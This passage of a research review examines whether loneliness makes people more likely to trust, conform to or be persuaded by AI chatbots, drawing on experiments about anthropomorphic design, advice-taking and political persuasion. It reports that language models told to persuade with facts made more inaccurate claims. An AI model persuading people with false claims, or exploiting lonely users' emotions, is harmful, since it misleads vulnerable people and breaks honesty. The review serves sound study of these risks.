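People who attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT said they trusted its advice more in general (r = 0.25), but they didn't follow it more. Studies that measure only self-reported trust are therefore weak evidence about whether people follow a chatbot's advice.

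To explain why seeing experience in an AI went with less advice-taking, Colombatto and colleagues suggest that an emotional AI may seem volatile, biased or unpredictable. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) similarly interprets the finding as reduced trust in something with human-like flaws. The experiment didn't test either explanation.

The study also measured mind attribution without manipulating it, so the links may have other causes, such as general enthusiasm about AI. People might also have rated the AI as intelligent to justify having followed its advice, although intelligence ratings were about the same whether people gave them before or after the advice.

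The researchers asked participants how often they used social AI apps such as Replika, but did not measure loneliness. More frequent users attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT and took less of its advice. This is the opposite of what one would expect from the claim about lonely people, though many participants had never used such an app. The advice was also about country populations, an impersonal subject, and the researchers note that attributed emotion may matter more for advice about relationships or mental health.

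### Changing what people believe about chatbots

*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the way language models are presented changes how much of a mind people see in them. People were randomly assigned to watch a video of up to five minutes that presented the models as machines, tools or companions, or to watch no video. In the first of two studies, with 470 participants, the companion group rated the models' cognitive capacities at 5.0 out of 7, compared with about 4.5 in the other groups. It also rated their emotional capacities higher, at 2.15 compared with about 1.6.

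The second study, with 604 people who used language models rarely or occasionally, also tested reliance. Participants answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictitious system called Theta, whose answers were wrong half the time. The companion video again increased mind attribution but did not noticeably change reliance. Participants gave the same answer as Theta 76.6% of the time after the companion video and 75.8% without a video.

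However, this result doesn't rule out a small effect. In an exploratory analysis, people who attributed more cognitive capacity to language models agreed with Theta more often, with about 18% higher odds of agreement for each extra point of attribution. Emotional attributions made no detectable difference. If the cognitive link were causal, the half-point increase from the video would raise agreement by only about 1.5 percentage points, from 75.8% to 77.3%. The estimate for each group was uncertain by about 5 percentage points in either direction, so the study could easily have missed an effect of that size, though it makes a large effect unlikely.

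The machine video did not change how much mind people attributed to language models, but its viewers agreed with fewer of the answers in which Theta contradicted itself (57%, compared with 62% across all groups). People can evidently become more careful with a chatbot without changing their view of whether it has a mind.

### Names, faces and voices

Other experiments change the chatbot itself. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these, in which 2,400 people in six countries chatted with a chatbot for at least four minutes about everyday topics such as food. The most human-like version had a name, wrote informally, varied its response speed and expressed warmth and empathy, while the least human-like version was neutral and factual.

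Participants rated the human-like version higher on seven of ten qualities, including warmth and feelings, but not on intelligence, competence or consciousness. They then played a game in which they decided how many of 100 points to entrust to the chatbot. They entrusted almost exactly the same amount to both versions, and the researchers could rule out a difference of more than 0.2 standard deviations. Participants did write more messages to the human-like version.

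This is good evidence that a chatbot can seem warmer and more human without people trusting it more. It also fits the idea that trust depends on perceived competence, which did not change. But it doesn't show what would happen if perceived competence did change, and entrusting points to a chatbot is different from taking its advice. Some countries also differed from the average. Human-like design tended to increase engagement and stated trust in Brazil, while one version reduced stated trust in Japan.

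*More Isn't Always Better* (2026) directly measured whether people followed AI advice. Online workers, mostly in Japan, made 50 predictions about people's income, whether offenders would reoffend, or whether someone would want a second date. Three AI advisers gave predictions, either plainly or with a human face, a name and a conversational style. A separate check confirmed that the human-like advisers gave a stronger impression of having intentions, emotions or a personality.

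Participants switched to the advisers' majority answer about equally often with plain and human-like advisers for income (64% and 63%) and reoffending (40% and 41%). For dating, the rates were 45% and 52%. That difference was not statistically significant, but with about 30 people per group, the study could reliably detect only large effects. The researchers also reused the plain-adviser group from an earlier study instead of assigning people to both versions at random. Human-like advisers could therefore still have a modest effect when the advice is about dating, the most personal of the three subjects.

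In the reoffending task, people switched more often if they felt that the AI was more intelligent than they were, whether the advisers were plain (r = 0.43) or human-like (r = 0.48). The correlation was not significant for income or dating. These are correlations in small groups, but they point in the same direction as the results on ChatGPT and Theta.

Surface cues may also have little effect. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) compared eight designs that combined human-like or machine-like photos, names and writing styles. The design explained only about 1.6% of the variation in how human the chatbot seemed, and writing style mattered most. In *CompanionSim* (2026), people even gave companion chatbots lower trust ratings when the chatbots' messages claimed a personal relationship or described the chatbot as reasoning.

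*Knowledge is power?* (Vonschallen, Thür and colleagues, 2026) gave chatbots an outgoing, assertive personality and had them recommend changes to how people divided time or money between several options. The personality did not noticeably affect how far people followed the recommendations. The study found some evidence that chatbots were more persuasive when they had information about the subject or the user. Its 113 participants may have been too few to detect an effect of personality, and it didn't directly manipulate people's belief that the chatbot had a mind.

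*Whale You Go Green?* (Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn, 2026) is the clearest counterexample. The researchers randomly assigned 576 Americans to talk about sustainability with one of four speaking avatars, to talk about it with a text chatbot, or to have no conversation. The avatars were a beluga whale, versions of Greta Thunberg and Emma Watson, and an unnamed woman. The avatars and the chatbot all had access to the same facts. In a simulated shopping task, people who had talked with any of the avatars chose more sustainable products than people who had used the text chatbot. The avatars' advantage over the text chatbot was almost as large as their advantage over no conversation, which suggests that the text chatbot made little difference.

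So human-like presentation can increase compliance. But the avatars added a face, a voice and spoken conversation together, and the experiment did not vary mind attribution separately, so belief in a mind may not have contributed to the increase. The whale spoke as an animal suffering from the loss of its habitat, yet the avatars did not differ significantly in their immediate effect on product choices. If an appearance of feeling had caused the increase, the whale should have had a clear advantage over the unnamed woman.

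Human-like presentation seems to matter less when a chatbot gives people strong arguments. In *Just the Facts* (2026), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had AI systems try to talk people out of conspiracy theories they believed. Across two experiments with 2,193 Americans, they removed possible reasons for the AI's persuasiveness one at a time. The AI still persuaded people when they knew it was trying to change their minds, when the researchers presented the exchange as a debate, and when it sent a single message instead of having a conversation.

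The effect weakened substantially only when the researchers told the model to persuade without facts or reasoned arguments. The model still told people that the theory was false, so this version should have worked nearly as well if they had mainly been deferring to its verdict. The researchers neither manipulated nor measured mind attribution, but their results suggest that it explains little of this kind of persuasion.

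### The kind of mind the argument needs

Believing that a chatbot has feelings or other experiences is most likely to affect whether people follow its advice when that advice is personal. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, examined more than 2,000 conversations. Warmth, competence and cognitive empathy (understanding what someone else feels) predicted trust, and these effects were stronger on personal subjects such as relationships. But the study treated both anthropomorphism and trust as outcomes, so it doesn't show that one led to the other. Users can also find a chatbot warm without believing that it feels anything.

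For factual advice, the claim about lonely people holds only if they attribute more intelligence to chatbots than other people do. No study described so far has shown that they do. The Replika trial and the Chinese student survey both used scales that combined the perceived ability to think with the perceived ability to feel, and loneliness had little or no correlation with the total scores. Tian and colleagues found that students who anthropomorphised AI more had a stronger need to belong, but the researchers did not measure loneliness, and their scale included items such as whether the AI "thinks and behaves like a human". Schimmelpfennig and colleagues list lonely people among the groups that researchers still need to study.

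It is also not obvious why loneliness would have this effect. Wanting company might lead someone to hope that a chatbot cares about them, but it wouldn't make the chatbot seem better informed about the population of Colombia. The ChatGPT results suggest that if loneliness increased only the belief that chatbots have feelings, lonely people would follow chatbots' factual advice slightly less than other people do, or about as much.

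## Do lonely people give way more to other people's opinions, and to AI's?

Loneliness could make people defer to a chatbot even if they see no mind in it. If lonely people tend to go along with other people's opinions, they might also go along with an AI system's out of habit. Psychologists disagree about whether lonely people do go along with others, and there are plausible reasons for both views.

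Hu, Zheng and Huang (2020), in *Absence and Presence of Human Interaction*, describe two views of how loneliness affects conformity. On the reconnection view, the pain of loneliness is useful because it drives people to look for company. Lonely people should therefore conform more than others do, since agreeing with people is one way to be liked. On the withdrawal view, lonely people expect rejection, so they avoid others and trust them less, which keeps them lonely and should make them conform less.

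Parts of the withdrawal view have support. *Revisiting the cognitive and behavioral aspects of loneliness* cites research in which lonely people anticipated rejection, interpreted social information negatively and avoided others. But people who avoid others may still give weight to their opinions. Someone who fears rejection might stay away from a party, or might go and agree with everyone there.

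### Ostracism, approval and conformity

One way to test the reconnection view is to make people feel left out and then ask them for something. In *Ostracism increases social susceptibility*, Carter-Sowell, Chen and Williams (2008) had 65 students play Cyberball, a computer game in which three players throw a ball to each other. The students thought the other two players were people, but a program controlled both. Some students received about a third of the throws, while others received two at the start and then no more. Each student then sat in a waiting room with someone in a marching-band T-shirt who had supposedly not been in the game. This person asked the student to pledge money to the band.

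Students whom the other players had ignored pledged more (p = 0.013). More of them also pledged something (58% compared with 32%), though that difference was not statistically significant. It made no noticeable difference whether the request came on its own, after a few easy questions, or after a request for $100 that everyone refused.

The researchers assigned students to the two versions of the game at random, so this is good evidence that ostracism caused the larger pledges. But being ignored for five minutes is very different from being lonely for years, and giving someone money is different from believing what they say. The person from the band was also in the room and could think well of a student who gave. Ignored students were also in a worse mood, and some may have given to cheer themselves up.

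Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, found no convincing relationship between people's need for social approval and how much they conformed. They repeated Solomon Asch's 1950s experiments with 210 people in Switzerland. Participants judged the lengths of lines alongside a group of actors, who gave the wrong answer on most of the tasks. In the standard version, participants made errors 33% of the time, and they went along with the group on political questions 38% of the time. Of the traits the researchers tested, which included intelligence and self-esteem, only openness had a convincing relationship with conformity. They didn't measure loneliness, but their result casts some doubt on the idea that wanting acceptance makes people much more likely to conform.

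*Basic temperament components of loneliness, shyness, and conformity* (Mehrabian and Stefl, 1995) compared questionnaire scores for loneliness and conformity with three dimensions of temperament: how pleasant a person's feelings usually are, how easily the person becomes aroused, and how dominant or submissive the person is. People who conformed more tended to be more submissive, but conformity was unrelated to the other two dimensions. Lonelier people tended to have more unpleasant feelings and, to a lesser extent, to be more submissive.

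This suggests that lonely people may conform slightly more because they are slightly more submissive. Suppose dominance correlated at −0.6 with conformity and −0.2 with loneliness. If nothing else connected loneliness and conformity, their correlation would be small, at −0.6 × −0.2 = 0.12. Submissiveness was also a much stronger component of depression than of loneliness, so even a small link between loneliness and conformity might come from depression.

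### What lonely people choose

In *The Lonely Consumer*, Wang, Zhu and Shiv (2012) studied how lonely people respond to majority opinion. Krakovsky (2011), writing for Stanford's business school, describes an experiment in which people read about a film with an average rating of either 2.5 or 3.5 stars out of 5. Most people found the film more appealing with the higher rating, but lonely people preferred it with the lower one. This result is hard to interpret, because a film can average 2.5 stars either because a minority love it or because nearly everyone finds it mediocre.

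In another experiment, students chose a piece of art after learning that either 80% or 20% of past buyers liked the artist's work. Lonely students favoured art that only a minority had liked when it was for their own room. When it was for a public space, they went along with the majority, as other students did.

Wang, Zhu and Shiv explain the difference by arguing that a minority choice fits how lonely people feel, but in public they worry about what others will think of them. The reconnection and withdrawal views could therefore each be right in different settings. People usually talk to chatbots in private, so if this explanation is right, a lonely user would have little reason to conform unless they felt the chatbot was judging them. However, these experiments were about taste. A student can dislike a popular painting without thinking its admirers are mistaken, whereas rejecting an answer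 to a factual question means thinking it is wrong.

*Rise of 'Lonely' Consumers in the Post-COVID-19 Era* (Wang, Wong and Yuen, 2021) reviewed 56 articles and found similar conflicts throughout this research. Lonely or excluded people preferred popular products in some studies and distinctive ones in others. One proposed explanation is that exclusion can threaten different needs. People who feel they have lost control or no longer matter may want to stand out, while people who feel they no longer belong may try harder to please.

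Another explanation is that people try to fit in only when they think it could work. *To Be or Not to Be Unique?* (Wan, Xu and Ding, 2014) found that people who thought the cause of their exclusion was unlikely to change preferred distinctive products more than included people did. Someone who missed one dinner because of a mix-up can hope to be invited to the next, but someone who thinks the group will never like her has little to gain by copying its tastes.

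The review also reports that lonely consumers tend to respond better to advertising that appeals to their feelings than to advertising that gives reasons, although this seems to vary with culture. A lonely person might therefore be unmoved by a majority opinion but easily swayed by a touching story. If so, no single measure of influence would show whether lonely people are easier to influence in general.

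### Recent and long-lasting loneliness

Haihambo and colleagues try to explain the conflicting results by how long people have been lonely. Their account uses predictive processing, a theory in which the brain constantly predicts what will happen and compares its predictions with what does. The brain can respond to a mismatch, called a prediction error, by changing its expectations, changing the person's behaviour so that events fit the expectations better, or discounting the evidence.

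In a simple version of the theory:

new expectation = old expectation + weight × (what happened − old expectation)

The weight depends on how reliable the brain judges the new evidence to be, compared with its existing expectation. Suppose a woman expects her new colleagues' friendliness to be 2 out of 10, but one colleague's friendliness toward her is 8. If the weight is 0.5, her expectation rises to 5. If the weight is 0.1, it rises only to 2.6, and she will probably still turn down an invitation to lunch.

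In this account, someone who has recently become lonely still expects good company and notices that it is missing. Agreeing with others is a way to get it back. Isolation may also leave people tired, and going along with others takes less effort than arguing. But if disappointments continue long enough, the person comes to expect rejection and discounts friendly gestures that might otherwise change that expectation. Haihambo and colleagues predict that such a person will distrust others, feel less a part of the group and conform less.

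Haihambo and colleagues note that one study found lonely people followed COVID-19 precautions less, while another found people with emotional loneliness followed them more. Differences in how long people had been lonely could explain this, but sex may also matter. In one study they cite, lonely women tended to conform more, whereas lonely men were less confident and more reluctant to state their opinions publicly. With so many possible moderators, almost any result is easy to explain, so researchers need to test the account using predictions they state in advance.

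Thomas, Towner and colleagues (2025), in *Social isolation impacts risk perception but not peer influence in mid-adolescence*, ran an experiment on short-term isolation. Forty people aged 16 to 19 each spent three and a half to four hours alone in a room on two days, once with their phones and other devices and once without. Afterwards, they rated how risky various activities were, saw what they believed was the average rating from other young people, and rated the activities again. They had also done the task on an earlier day without isolation.

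Isolation made participants feel lonelier, but it did not significantly affect how often they moved towards their peers' ratings (p = 0.189) or how far they moved (p = 0.079). The researchers had predicted in their preregistration that isolation would make participants more open to their peers' influence. Participants did respond to the ratings they saw. They changed their own ratings on 43% of trials, and about four in five of those changes were towards their peers' ratings.

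This counts against a large effect of short isolation on conformity, but 40 participants are too few to rule out a small one. The supposed peers were anonymous and absent, so agreeing with them could not win anyone's approval. Students who pledged money to the marching band had a person in front of them, which might be why ostracism had an effect there. Being ignored by other players may also hurt more than sitting alone for an afternoon as part of a study. The experiment could not test the prediction about chronic loneliness, because the researchers excluded people who were already very lonely.

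Evidence on whether lonely people distrust others is mixed. In *Willingness to trust is reduced by loneliness and paranoia* (Bellucci, Keramati and colleagues, 2025), 54 people, 29 of whom had a psychotic disorder, played an investment game with three computer programs they believed were people. In each of 20 rounds with a partner, participants received £10 and decided how much to send to that partner. The game tripled that amount, and the partner returned some of it.

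Lonelier participants sent less to partners who had been returning a lot, perhaps because they feared a betrayal. But in a mathematical model fitted to the choices, lonelier people seemed more willing overall to act on what they expected from a partner. Lonely people who also had many paranoid thoughts were less willing to do so after a partner had become more generous. Bellucci and colleagues also cite studies in which lonelier people trusted strangers more in one-off anonymous games, so lonely people don't always distrust others. Some of the distrust may come from paranoia, which often accompanies loneliness (the correlation between the two was 0.58 in this study).

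### Fraud

Carter-Sowell and colleagues worry that ostracism could make people easy prey for salespeople, con artists and cult recruiters. Their experiment didn't test this, because the students who pledged money to a marching band weren't being deceived. But it had an advantage over counting fraud victims, because each student received one request from one person, so a difference in pledges couldn't have come from some students being asked more often.

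Outside the laboratory, people differ in how often someone tries to deceive them, as well as in how easily they are deceived. A lonely pensioner who is usually at home might answer twice as many scam calls as one who is often out with friends, and so be about twice as likely to lose money, even if each call is no more likely to fool him. Criminals might also look for lonely people, for example on dating sites.

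Even if surveys find more fraud among lonely people, this doesn't show that lonely people are easier to fool. The fraud may have made them lonely. Someone who loses their savings to a romance scammer also loses what seemed to be a relationship, and may be too ashamed to tell their family. To measure susceptibility, researchers would have to count the scam attempts that people rejected as well as those that succeeded, or send everyone the same harmless imitation of a scam.

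### Four opinions from people or from AI

*Conforming to AI vs. humans* (Lee, Oh and Jeong, 2026) directly tested whether lonely people conform more to AI. The researchers randomly assigned 354 adults in South Korea to see opinions from either AI (167 participants) or people (187 participants). Before the tasks, participants completed questionnaires about loneliness and about how often others ignored or excluded them. The researchers did not try to make anyone feel lonely or excluded.

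Participants made eight judgements on scales from 1 to 10. Half were relatively objective, such as estimating the number of blue shapes in a picture or the length of a person's arm. The others were subjective, such as judging someone's personality from a picture or deciding whether an artwork seemed slow-paced or fast-paced. After each judgement, participants saw four opinions that were close to each other, rated how credible each one was, and answered again. Both groups saw the same numbers, but one group saw them next to common Korean names and icons of people, and the other next to the names and logos of well-known AI services.

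The researchers measured conformity by how much closer people moved to the average of the four opinions:

conformity = (distance before − distance after) / (distance before + distance after)

Someone who first answers 3, sees opinions that average 7.2, and then answers 5 has reduced the distance from 4.2 to 2.2. Their conformity is 2.0 / 6.4, or about 0.31. A person who doesn't move scores 0, and a person who moves away gets a negative score. Moving halfway gives a score of 0.33 here but 0.5 on the weight of advice, so the two measures aren't directly comparable.

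Participants conformed more to AI opinions than to human ones overall, but lonelier participants conformed less to AI. Self-reported exclusion had a similar pattern:

| | Change in conformity to AI opinions per point | Change in conformity to human opinions per point | Test of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.06 (p = 0.002) | 0.01 (p = 0.553) | p = 0.007 |
| Social exclusion | −0.07 (p = 0.003) | −0.001 (p = 0.949) | p = 0.025 |

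The relationship is modest. With a drop of 0.06, someone who would otherwise move halfway towards the AI opinions moves about 43% of the way. The two rows are not independent evidence, because the same people answered both questionnaires and lonely people often feel excluded.

The interaction between loneliness and source tests the difference in the last column. It shows that loneliness had a different relationship with conformity to AI than with conformity to people. This is different from b3 in the model of persuasion, which compares people who had an AI conversation with people who had none, because everyone in this experiment saw four opinions. The closest equivalent to b3 is the slope of −0.06 within the AI group, because conformity already measures how far someone moved. That slope is negative, while the claim that lonely people give way more predicts a positive one.

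However, no control group answered twice without seeing opinions in between, so some of the change in people's answers may be ordinary inconsistency, which could differ between lonely people and others. The interaction helps with this problem, because if lonelier people were simply more stubborn or used the scales differently, they should also have conformed less to human opinions, and they did not.

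The cause may be something that often accompanies loneliness, such as depression, or differences in people's experiences with AI services. The study didn't record how long people had been lonely. The predictive-processing account would explain lower conformity among chronically lonely people, but under that account they should also conform less to human opinions.

The result may largely reflect excluded people not giving AI the extra weight that others gave it, so it doesn't show that lonely people are especially resistant to AI. On the published coefficients for exclusion, someone with an exclusion score of 1 conformed about 0.12 more to AI than to people. This gap shrinks as exclusion increases and disappears at a score of about 2.7, above which people conformed slightly less to AI.

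Participants conformed less on subjective tasks than on objective ones, whether the opinions came from AI or from people. The researchers predicted that AI's advantage over people would be larger on objective tasks, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.238). An exploratory analysis found a clear preference for AI only when participants estimated the number of shapes. The main analysis of loneliness combines all the tasks, so it doesn't show whether lonely people would also conform less to AI on more personal questions. None of the tasks asked participants about their own lives, and nobody had a conversation with the AI.

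### Why lonelier people might conform less to AI

Lee and colleagues suggest that people who feel excluded go along with others when doing so might help them reconnect, and that AI doesn't seem able to offer real acceptance. This could explain why loneliness didn't increase conformity to AI, but not why loneliness reduced it, unless lonely people are also more sceptical of AI or less interested in it. It also doesn't fit the results for human opinions, since lonelier people should have conformed more to those. The researchers respond that a name and an icon may have given people too little reason to hope for a connection. But then neither source offered any prospect of acceptance, so the difference between them needs another explanation.

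The researchers had also expected exclusion to have a stronger relationship with conformity to people than with conformity to AI, and found the reverse. The result could still be right, but they explained it after seeing the data, so the explanation needs a new test. Cultural differences might also keep the result from holding in other countries. The researchers point to East Asian studies in which lonely people anthropomorphised machines less, possibly because they were withdrawing to protect themselves.

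A simpler possibility is that lonelier participants found the AI opinions less credible. People who rated the opinions as more credible conformed more, which fits the evidence that perceived competence matters more than perceived feeling when people take AI advice. Haihambo and colleagues also cite research in which people conformed less to robots that kept giving wrong information. But the analyses of loneliness and exclusion that produced the interactions did not include the credibility ratings. If loneliness had much less effect on conformity to AI among people who found the opinions equally credible, that would suggest lonely people were judging the AI as a source of information, not looking to it for acceptance. The researchers published their data, so others could check this without a new experiment.

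## What trials of AI advice and persuasion can say about lonely users

Participants in the South Korean experiment saw opinions attributed to AI but never talked with an AI system. Larger trials have measured what people do or believe after talking with one about a personal problem or politics. These trials estimate the average effect well but provide much less evidence on whether the effect is larger for lonely people, partly because the researchers were asking other questions and partly because such a difference is hard to detect.

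### Following a chatbot's personal advice

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, ran a trial of personal advice with 2,302 adults who broadly matched the UK population (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025, *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being*). Participants chose health, careers or relationships as their subject. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of nine groups for a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o, then one of the most popular language models. Eight groups discussed a personal problem, and the ninth, the control group, discussed a hobby or interest.

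Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of people in the eight advice groups said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% in the control group. In half of the advice groups, the model's instructions included personal information about the participant. This raised the share who said they followed the advice from 73.6% to 77.7%, or about 4 percentage points (95% interval 0.2 to 8).

The 75.6% doesn't measure how much the AI changed people's behaviour. No group received advice from a person or went without advice, so the trial can't show how many participants would have started exercising or phoned their sister anyway. The chatbot also advised the control group, but about hobbies, so the comparison shows that people reported following AI advice more often when it concerned a personal problem. Some participants may also have misremembered, or given the answer they thought the researchers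 wanted.

The trial did not test whether lonely people followed the advice more. The researchers looked at age, gender, education, religious belief, experience with chatbots, the severity of the problem and the stakes of the advice. They asked "Do you often feel lonely or excluded?" only of people who had chosen relationships as their topic. It was one of 16 questions meant to help those people settle on something to discuss.

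Religious believers had about 60% higher odds of following the advice than other participants. Younger people and more experienced chatbot users were also more likely to follow it. If lonely people use chatbots more, they might follow more advice for that reason, though the link with experience is only a correlation. In the earlier study of ChatGPT's advice about country populations, frequent users of social AI apps relied less on it.

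Before the conversation, everyone also completed short questionnaires on depression, anxiety and social well-being. The researchers used these to measure how the conversation affected people, not to predict who would follow the advice. Well-being was slightly lower right after discussing a personal problem than after discussing a hobby, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. The researchers could use the same data to check whether people who started out in a low mood followed more advice, a useful first test even without a loneliness scale.

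The trial's closest measure of need was the severity of the problem, which combined the participant's own rating with a language model's rating of the conversation. People were most likely to follow advice about problems of intermediate severity. They were least likely to follow it when they rated the problem as very severe, although 62% still said they had. This is some evidence against the idea that people in the most trouble are the most compliant. But severity doesn't measure loneliness, since a lonely person may ask about something as minor as a sore knee.

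People with relationship problems were not unusually likely to follow the advice either. They did so 70.5% of the time, compared with 73.0% for health and 64.8% for careers, and only the gap between health and careers was statistically significant. The content of the advice seems to have mattered more. People were more likely to follow advice that surprised them, and more likely to act after conversations that contained more advice. These are also correlations, because the researchers did not randomly assign how surprising the advice was or how much of it each person received.

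### Five days of relationship advice

Twenty minutes is too short to form much of a relationship. A longer Google DeepMind study, *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), had participants spend 15 to 20 minutes a day for five days in a row talking with a chatbot about their relationships with other people. The analysis covers 992 people who finished all five sessions. The researchers randomly assigned them to a chatbot that remembered nothing between sessions, one that received summaries of their earlier conversations, or one that received a profile based on a long questionnaire.

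After each session, participants chose one of seven pictures to show how close they felt to the chatbot, and rated their willingness to act on that day's advice from 1 to 7. Closeness rose by about 0.15 points per session, or 0.6 points from the first day to the fifth, at a similar rate in all three groups. Willingness to act on the advice rose by about 0.08 points per session with the chatbot that remembered nothing.

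Personalisation initially made people less willing to act on the advice, by 0.34 points in the memory group and 0.39 in the profile group. The profile group then caught up by about 0.05 points per session, closing roughly half of the gap by the fifth day. Memory can't explain the memory group's low start, because the chatbot had nothing to remember on the first day. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the low start may be due to the different instructions given to the personalised models.

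Repeated conversation therefore seems to have mattered more for closeness than what the chatbot knew about the person. However, the topics also changed from day to day. People described an ideal relationship on the first day and planned a difficult conversation on the last, and planning a conversation leads more naturally to advice that someone could act on. Closeness and willingness to act rose together, but this does not show that one caused the other.

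On the last day, participants listed unusual uses for a paperclip. An AI assistant offered suggestions they could copy, half of which were impossible. People in the personalised groups copied no more of the impossible suggestions than people in the control group. Participants took this test only once, so it doesn't show whether five days of conversation had made anyone less critical.

The study did not use a loneliness scale. The questionnaire asked whether people lived alone and whether they had recently ended a long-term relationship, but the paper reports no separate results for these groups. The data could show whether socially isolated people warmed to the chatbot faster, but not whether lonely people did.

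### Lonely older people and a virtual salesman

One survey did measure both loneliness and willingness to buy. In *Older adults' social responses to AI virtual humans in digital kinship contexts*, Zou and Huang (2026) showed 372 Chinese adults aged 65 or over six short videos about Jianguo, an AI-generated father, and his son. Each video moved from a family scene to Jianguo recommending either nail clippers or tea. Participants rated their loneliness on three items. They also rated how present Jianguo seemed, how much empathy they felt for him, and whether they would buy what he recommended.

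Lonelier people said they were more likely to buy, with a correlation of 0.59. The researchers' statistical model linked loneliness to intention to buy through Jianguo's apparent presence (0.250 × 0.325 = 0.081) and through empathy (0.279 × 0.410 = 0.114). Together, these links imply that people one standard deviation lonelier scored about 0.2 standard deviations higher on intention to buy.

These figures are not evidence that Jianguo influenced lonely people more. Everyone watched the same videos, and nobody saw the tea in an ordinary advertisement. Lonelier people might have been just as interested in the tea if a shop assistant had recommended it.

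The ratings are also a concern because agreeing with a statement always meant a higher score. People who tend to agree with statements regardless of their content would appear both lonelier and keener to buy. This probably doesn't explain everything, because loneliness correlated much more weakly (0.24) with ratings of how human Jianguo seemed. But on scales from 1 to 5, intention to buy averaged 4.0 and loneliness averaged 3.9, and that loneliness score is high enough to suggest either a lot of automatic agreement or an unusually lonely group.

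Zou and Huang also looked for combinations of ratings that tended to go with a strong intention to buy. The most stable combination was emotional appeal and empathy, whether or not the viewer was lonely. Loneliness was central only in combinations that also included feeling similar to Jianguo, and it was no longer central when the researchers changed the analysis settings.

The study also measured whether people intended to buy something cheap, rather than whether they bought it, and a video can't respond to the person watching it. A better test would randomly assign people to hear the same recommendation from Jianguo or from an ordinary advertisement, and check whether the difference in sales was larger among lonelier people.

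### What makes political conversations persuasive

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, reports three far larger experiments, which tested 19 language models on 76,977 adults in the UK. The models argued for set positions on 707 issues, in conversations averaging nine minutes. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

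The average persuasive effect was 9.4 percentage points. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o reached 11.8 points without extra training in persuasion. In the first experiment, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained a month later.

The researchers randomly varied the models' strategy. Telling a model to provide facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional checkable factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Across all the versions tested, the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness.

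Some more personal approaches were less persuasive than the simple instruction. One was deep canvassing, in which a canvasser listens without judgement and draws on personal experience. Another was moral reframing, which appeals to the listener's own values. Hackenburg and colleagues note that these methods may work less well when an AI system uses them, for example because people think it has less empathy. Giving the models information about the participant, such as age, politics and initial views on the issue, added only about 0.4 points.

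The main article gives no results for lonely people. It reports an effect of 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed with the model's position, compared with 9.4 points overall. Those who disagreed had more room to move toward that position, so a comparison of lonely people with others would need to account for each group's initial views.

Hackenburg and colleagues take the small benefit of personalisation as support for theories in which people respond to messages in much the same way. That small benefit is weak evidence against a large effect of loneliness, because personalisation helps only if different messages work best for different people. Suppose a factual argument moves most people 8 points and a personal story moves them 6, while the same messages move lonely people 16 and 12. The factual argument works best for everyone, so tailoring the message gains nothing, even though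 lonely people move twice as far.

### Why facts may work equally well on lonely people

A better reason to expect loneliness to matter little in these experiments is that people may change their minds because they learn something. If so, they don't need to like the chatbot or think it has feelings. Someone who learns that a proposed railway would halve her journey to work has a reason to support it, whether or not she is lonely. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which new information moved people's views in the same direction, largely regardless of their initial beliefs and demographics. The experiments on conspiracy theories also fit this explanation, because persuasion weakened once the model stopped using facts and arguments.

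Loneliness could still have an effect by keeping people in the conversation. Participants could leave after two exchanges without losing their payment, but on average they stayed for seven. A lonely person might stay longer for the company and hear more arguments. If ten extra claims added 0.3 points each, she would move 3 points further, even though each claim affected her no more than it would anyone else. This is only an illustration, because the 0.3 comes from comparing strategies, not people who talked for different lengths of time.

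People may also differ in whether they find out that a claim is false. A fact-checking model rated about 19% of the claims in the experiments as inaccurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, the accurate share of its claims fell from 78% to 62%. Someone who sees few people may be less likely to hear a correction than someone who discusses politics with friends. That would be an effect of social isolation rather than loneliness, so a loneliness questionnaire could miss it.

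The consumer research described earlier suggests that lonely people tend to respond better to emotional advertising than to reasons. If the same is true of conversations with AI, loneliness might make people easier to influence only when a chatbot appeals to their feelings. An experiment could test this by adding a loneliness questionnaire to the design used by Hackenburg and colleagues, who randomly assigned eight strategies, including storytelling.

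### Strangers and companions

In the political experiments, paid participants talked with an unfamiliar chatbot about a subject that someone else had chosen. But a person who has confided in the same companion for a year chooses when to talk, perhaps after an argument with her sister, and the companion may remember earlier arguments. She might accept a view of her sister from it that she would question from a chatbot she had just met. Experiments with unfamiliar chatbots can't detect influence that depends on that trust. Even five days may be too short, since closeness was still rising over the sessions of the Google DeepMind trial.

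But a trusted AI companion would not necessarily be more persuasive. If it mostly agrees with its user, it may strengthen her opinions more than it changes them. She might also resent a political argument from something she talks to for comfort. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would keep up long, demanding conversations about politics outside a survey, and they cite early work by Chen, Kalla, Le and others that suggests the same.

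Researchers could test whether familiarity matters by asking people to use one chatbot for several weeks. They would then randomly assign half of them to hear an argument from that chatbot and the other half to hear the same argument from a new one. If trust makes companion chatbots more persuasive, the familiar chatbot should change people's views more. If trust has a stronger effect on lonely people, that advantage should grow with loneliness. The trial would need many participants.

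### How many people a trial needs

Suppose a trial measures support for a policy from 0 to 100, and people's answers have a standard deviation of 25 points. The researchers randomly assign 2,000 people to two equal arms, one with a persuasive AI conversation and one without. The standard error of the average effect, which describes how much the estimate would vary by chance from one trial to another, is:

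25 × √(1/1,000 + 1/1,000) ≈ 1.1 points

Now suppose that 20% of the participants are lonely. Each arm then has 200 lonely people and 800 others, and the trial estimates the effect separately for each group. The difference between those two estimates contains the uncertainty of both:

√(2.5² + 1.25²) ≈ 2.8 points

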